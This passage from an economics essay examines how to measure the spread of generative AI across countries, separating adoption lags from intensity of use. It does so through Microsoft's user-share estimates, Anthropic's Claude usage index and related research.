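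Patel and colleagues calculate that, at the 2000 to 2019 rate of convergence, a typical developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap to its long-run income level. They find no meaningful fall in the overall spread of incomes between countries. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), developing economies other than China and India are on course for nearly a decade without convergence after the shocks since 2019.

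The change barely affects Comin and Mestieri's account of 1820 to 2000, because it began only at the end of that period. But it contradicts what their simulation implies for later years. In the simulation, non-Western growth is still 0.6 percentage points below Western growth in 2000, and the two rates become roughly equal only around 2100, so the income gap keeps widening for most of this century.

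Poor countries may have started to use technologies more intensively after about 2000, or their incomes may have converged with those of rich countries for other reasons, such as better economic policy. The recent convergence would support the link between technology use and income if intensity rose, but would make the link look much weaker if intensity kept falling behind. The CHAT dataset ends around 2003, too early to tell which happened.

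## What the distinction means for measuring the spread of AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, shows how quickly a technology can now arrive. WIPO compares it with the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to reach countries around the world. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. They used computers, phones and internet connections they already had, whereas countries had to put up wires before they could use telegraphs.

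### Arrival and the version in use

Comin and Mestieri define a country's adoption lag as the age of the best version of a technology in use there. If people in a country sign up for ChatGPT on the first day but can only use year-old models, the country has a lag of one year for as long as that continues. Measured by date of first use instead, ChatGPT's lag is close to zero almost everywhere.

If a country's lag is based on the best model anyone there has access to, a single company with the newest model would bring the lag close to zero, even if everyone else used an older, free one. A count of messages would not distinguish between the two models.

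Early chatbots did not fit Comin and Mestieri's assumption that a given version of a technology is equally productive everywhere. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), GPT-3.5, once the best model on ChatGPT's free tier, scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A Korean using GPT-3.5 got much less out of it when working in Korean than an American using the same version.

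The share of South Koreans who use AI rose from about 26 percent to over 30 percent in the second half of 2025. Microsoft attributes the growth partly to AI models' improved Korean, but also to government policy and a craze for AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli, so the figures do not isolate the effect of language.

### Counting users

Microsoft publishes the most widely available comparison of AI use between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts with usage data collected through its own products and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The estimates depend more on these adjustments in countries where few people use Microsoft's software.

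The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The figures for the second quarter come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Global North (% using AI) | Global South (% using AI) | Gap (percentage points) | South as % of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
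| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 57 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 57 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 56 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 56 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, with adoption growing more than twice as fast in the North in early 2026, which is true in percentage points. But over the four periods, the user share grew by 26 percent of its starting level in the North and 24 percent in the South, so the ratio between the two shares hardly changed. The gap was therefore almost constant on the logarithmic scale that Comin and Mestieri use for intensity.

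The choice also changes which countries appear to be gaining. The ten economies with the largest increases in percentage points in the second half of 2025 were all high-income. When Microsoft instead ranked economies by percentage growth between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, South Korea and Japan were near the top, but the first fifteen also included Mongolia, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia.

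A gap in percentage points can widen even if the South is only following the North with a delay. On an S-shaped curve, the group that is ahead reaches the steep part first, so the gap grows for a while and later closes. Suppose both groups follow the same logistic curve towards 100 percent, with the delay implied by their positions in the first half of 2025. When the North reached 28.8 percent, the South would have been at 17.0 percent, a gap of 11.8 points. Delay alone would therefore account for about 2 of the 2.8 points by which the gap widened. Four observations are too few to show whether both groups will level off at the same share, which is what matters in the long run.

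Internet access accounts for a little over half of the proportional gap in AI use between the North and the South. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 90.1 percent of people in the North and 65.7 percent in the South had access. Dividing the user shares by these numbers implies that about 31 percent of people online in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI. Some of the effect of access comes from Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to calculate the user shares.

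Microsoft also reports that "intensity of use" increased in the leading economies. Its evidence is that more than 30 percent of working-age people now use AI in 26 economies. In the terms used here, that is a higher share of users, and someone who tried a chatbot once during the quarter counts the same as someone who worked with one all day.

### Counting how much people use AI

AI use in programming has grown much faster than the share of people who use AI. Microsoft reports that on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) associated with AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. It also reports that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose by less than a fifth, from 15.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Pull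 requests cover only one kind of work, so total use of AI may not have grown nearly as fast, but a count of users would miss almost all growth of this kind.

Surveys can get closer to measuring how much people use AI. The economist Alexander Bick and his co-authors compare workers in the United States and Europe, looking at how much time AI saves as well as how many people use it. Simone Daniotti and co-authors measured use among programmers more directly. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in code on GitHub and estimated how much of developers' code came from AI. Developers contributed somewhat more code as that share rose, although more code does not always mean more useful software.

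Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes an index of how much each country uses its chatbot:

usage index = country's share of all Claude.ai use / country's share of the world's working-age population

A country with an index of 2 uses Claude twice as much as expected for its working-age population. It could have twice as many users per working-age person as the world average, or the same number who each use Claude twice as much. Claude could also be more popular there than its competitors. Because the index compares shares, it stays the same if use doubles everywhere.

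The index and Microsoft's user share rank countries differently. In Anthropic's 2025 data, Israel had the highest index, followed by Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. The United Arab Emirates, which leads Microsoft's ranking by a wide margin, was not in the top five. Israel was twelfth in Microsoft's figures for late 2025. People in Israel may use AI more heavily, or more of them may choose Claude, but neither dataset shows which explanation is right.

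An index based on one product is especially unreliable where people mostly use another. Microsoft found that the free chatbot from China's DeepSeek was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was gaining users across Africa. If someone in Ethiopia switches from Claude to DeepSeek, Ethiopia's index falls even though that person uses AI as much as before.

Anthropic's country index also leaves out businesses that connect Claude to their own software, so a country whose companies had built Claude into their products could have a low index and still use it a great deal. In a sample of these businesses' traffic, 77 percent of conversations showed automation, meaning that Claude did the work with little human input, compared with about half on Claude.ai.

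Even within Claude.ai, a conversation is an uneven unit of use, since one may produce a finished program and another may correct a sentence. People in countries with low use per person are more likely to hand over a whole task, while those in high-use countries more often work through it with Claude.

### Use per person or per dollar

Comparisons of use between countries also depend on whether one divides by population or by GDP. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person has, on average, about 0.7 percent higher Claude use per person. If that relation holds across a wide range of incomes, a country with a tenth of another's GDP per person has about a fifth of its Claude use per person (0.1 to the power 0.7), but about twice its use per dollar of GDP.

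The poorer country is far behind in use per person but ahead in use relative to income. Use per person is the better guide to how many people benefit from the technology and how much, while use per dollar of income indicates whether a country uses little of it even for its income. Much of the research on diffusion measures use relative to income.

The figure of twice the use per dollar, which is not Anthropic's calculation, is not an estimate of intensity in Comin and Mestieri's sense. Estimating intensity would also require removing the effects of wages, economy-wide conditions and any difference in adoption lags. The result would depend heavily on how demand responds to income. At Comin and Mestieri's lowest estimate, demand rises 1.58 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. With a tenth of the income, the poorer country would then be expected to have less than 3 percent of the richer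 country's use per person, so a fifth would be more than seven times the expected amount.

Across U.S. states, 1 percent higher GDP per person goes with 1.8 percent higher use of Claude per person, compared with 0.7 percent across countries. A state with 10 percent lower income per person therefore has about 17 percent lower use per person and about 8 percent lower use per dollar. Income also explains less of the variation between states than between countries. Anthropic's best guess is that the mix of industries matters. For example, people in Washington, D.C. often use Claude to edit documents, and Californians often use it to write code. The 0.7 figure therefore describes countries in 2025, and there is little reason to expect AI use in any one country to follow it as incomes rise.

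### Whether AI use is diverging

Electricity and the combustion engine brought both rapid growth and a great divergence in living standards. Based on the link with income, Anthropic warned that AI might do something similar if its effects prove largest in richer countries. The United Nations Development Programme has also warned that AI could widen the gaps between countries.

The economist Ilan Strauss has objected that the relation with income does not hold among middle-income countries, and that a comparison at a single date cannot show divergence. If he is right about middle-income countries, the 0.7 figure mostly reflects the gap between the richest and poorest countries, and is of little use for describing those in between. His second objection is correct either way, because data from a single date can show how large a gap is but not whether it is growing.

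Microsoft's repeated estimates avoid this problem, but they track one technology over time, whereas Comin and Mestieri found divergence across successive technologies. In their model, a country's relative intensity of use stays constant for any one technology. A quarterly change in the gap in AI use, whether it widens or narrows, therefore neither continues nor reverses the trend they found.

Extending the trend to AI requires comparing it with earlier technologies after adjusting for each one's stage of diffusion. The share of people who use AI in the South is 56 percent of the share in the North, while the equivalent figure for internet access is 73 percent. The internet has had decades longer to spread, so the lower figure for AI doesn't show that it is spreading less equally. A fair comparison would use internet figures from when the internet was equally new, but both figures would still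 count only users, without measuring how intensively they use each technology.

### What it would take to estimate intensity for AI

Fink and colleagues did not include generative AI among their 31 technologies, and it would have been hard to do so because telling a late start from light use usually takes many years of data. With the average parameters from the 2018 article, a country that got AI six months late would have about 19 percent less use three and a half years after the launch. A country that got it on the first day but had about 4.5 percent lower intensity would have the same gap.

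The method's quality checks would also exclude countries where AI arrived within days, because a lag that short would not differ significantly from zero. Even for 4G, with records from 2012 to 2023, the method produced usable estimates for only 32 of 54 countries. Researchers could fix the lag at zero instead of estimating it, but that would assume every country always had access to the newest models.

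Other things can also change the curve's shape. If a company releases a model that is much better in Korean, use in South Korea may accelerate just when the equation predicts a slowdown, and the method could then estimate too late a start date. For generative AI, the records from leading countries needed to estimate the equation's trend and curvature cover only a few years, during which the product changed from a chatbot that answers questions to agents that carry out whole programming tasks.

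Better data would have to record how much each country uses AI, in the same unit, over many periods. Hours of work done with AI, or tasks completed, would be more informative than logins. The data would also have to distinguish model versions, so that researchers could observe adoption lags directly. AI companies hold much of this information for their own services, but only figures combined across companies would show whether people had stopped using AI or changed providers. Company records would still miss some use, because anyone can download an open model such as DeepSeek's and run it on their own computer.

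Surveys by the economists Xavier Cirera, Diego Comin and Marcio Cruz offer a way to measure use inside firms. For individual tasks such as accounting or planning production, they record both the most advanced technology a firm has and the one it uses most. A company may own software that manages its accounts automatically and still do most of its bookkeeping in spreadsheets. The same two questions about AI would distinguish a firm that has bought a coding agent for a few engineers from a firm that uses one to write most of its software. Repeated across countries, the first question would help to measure adoption lags and the second would help to measure intensity.
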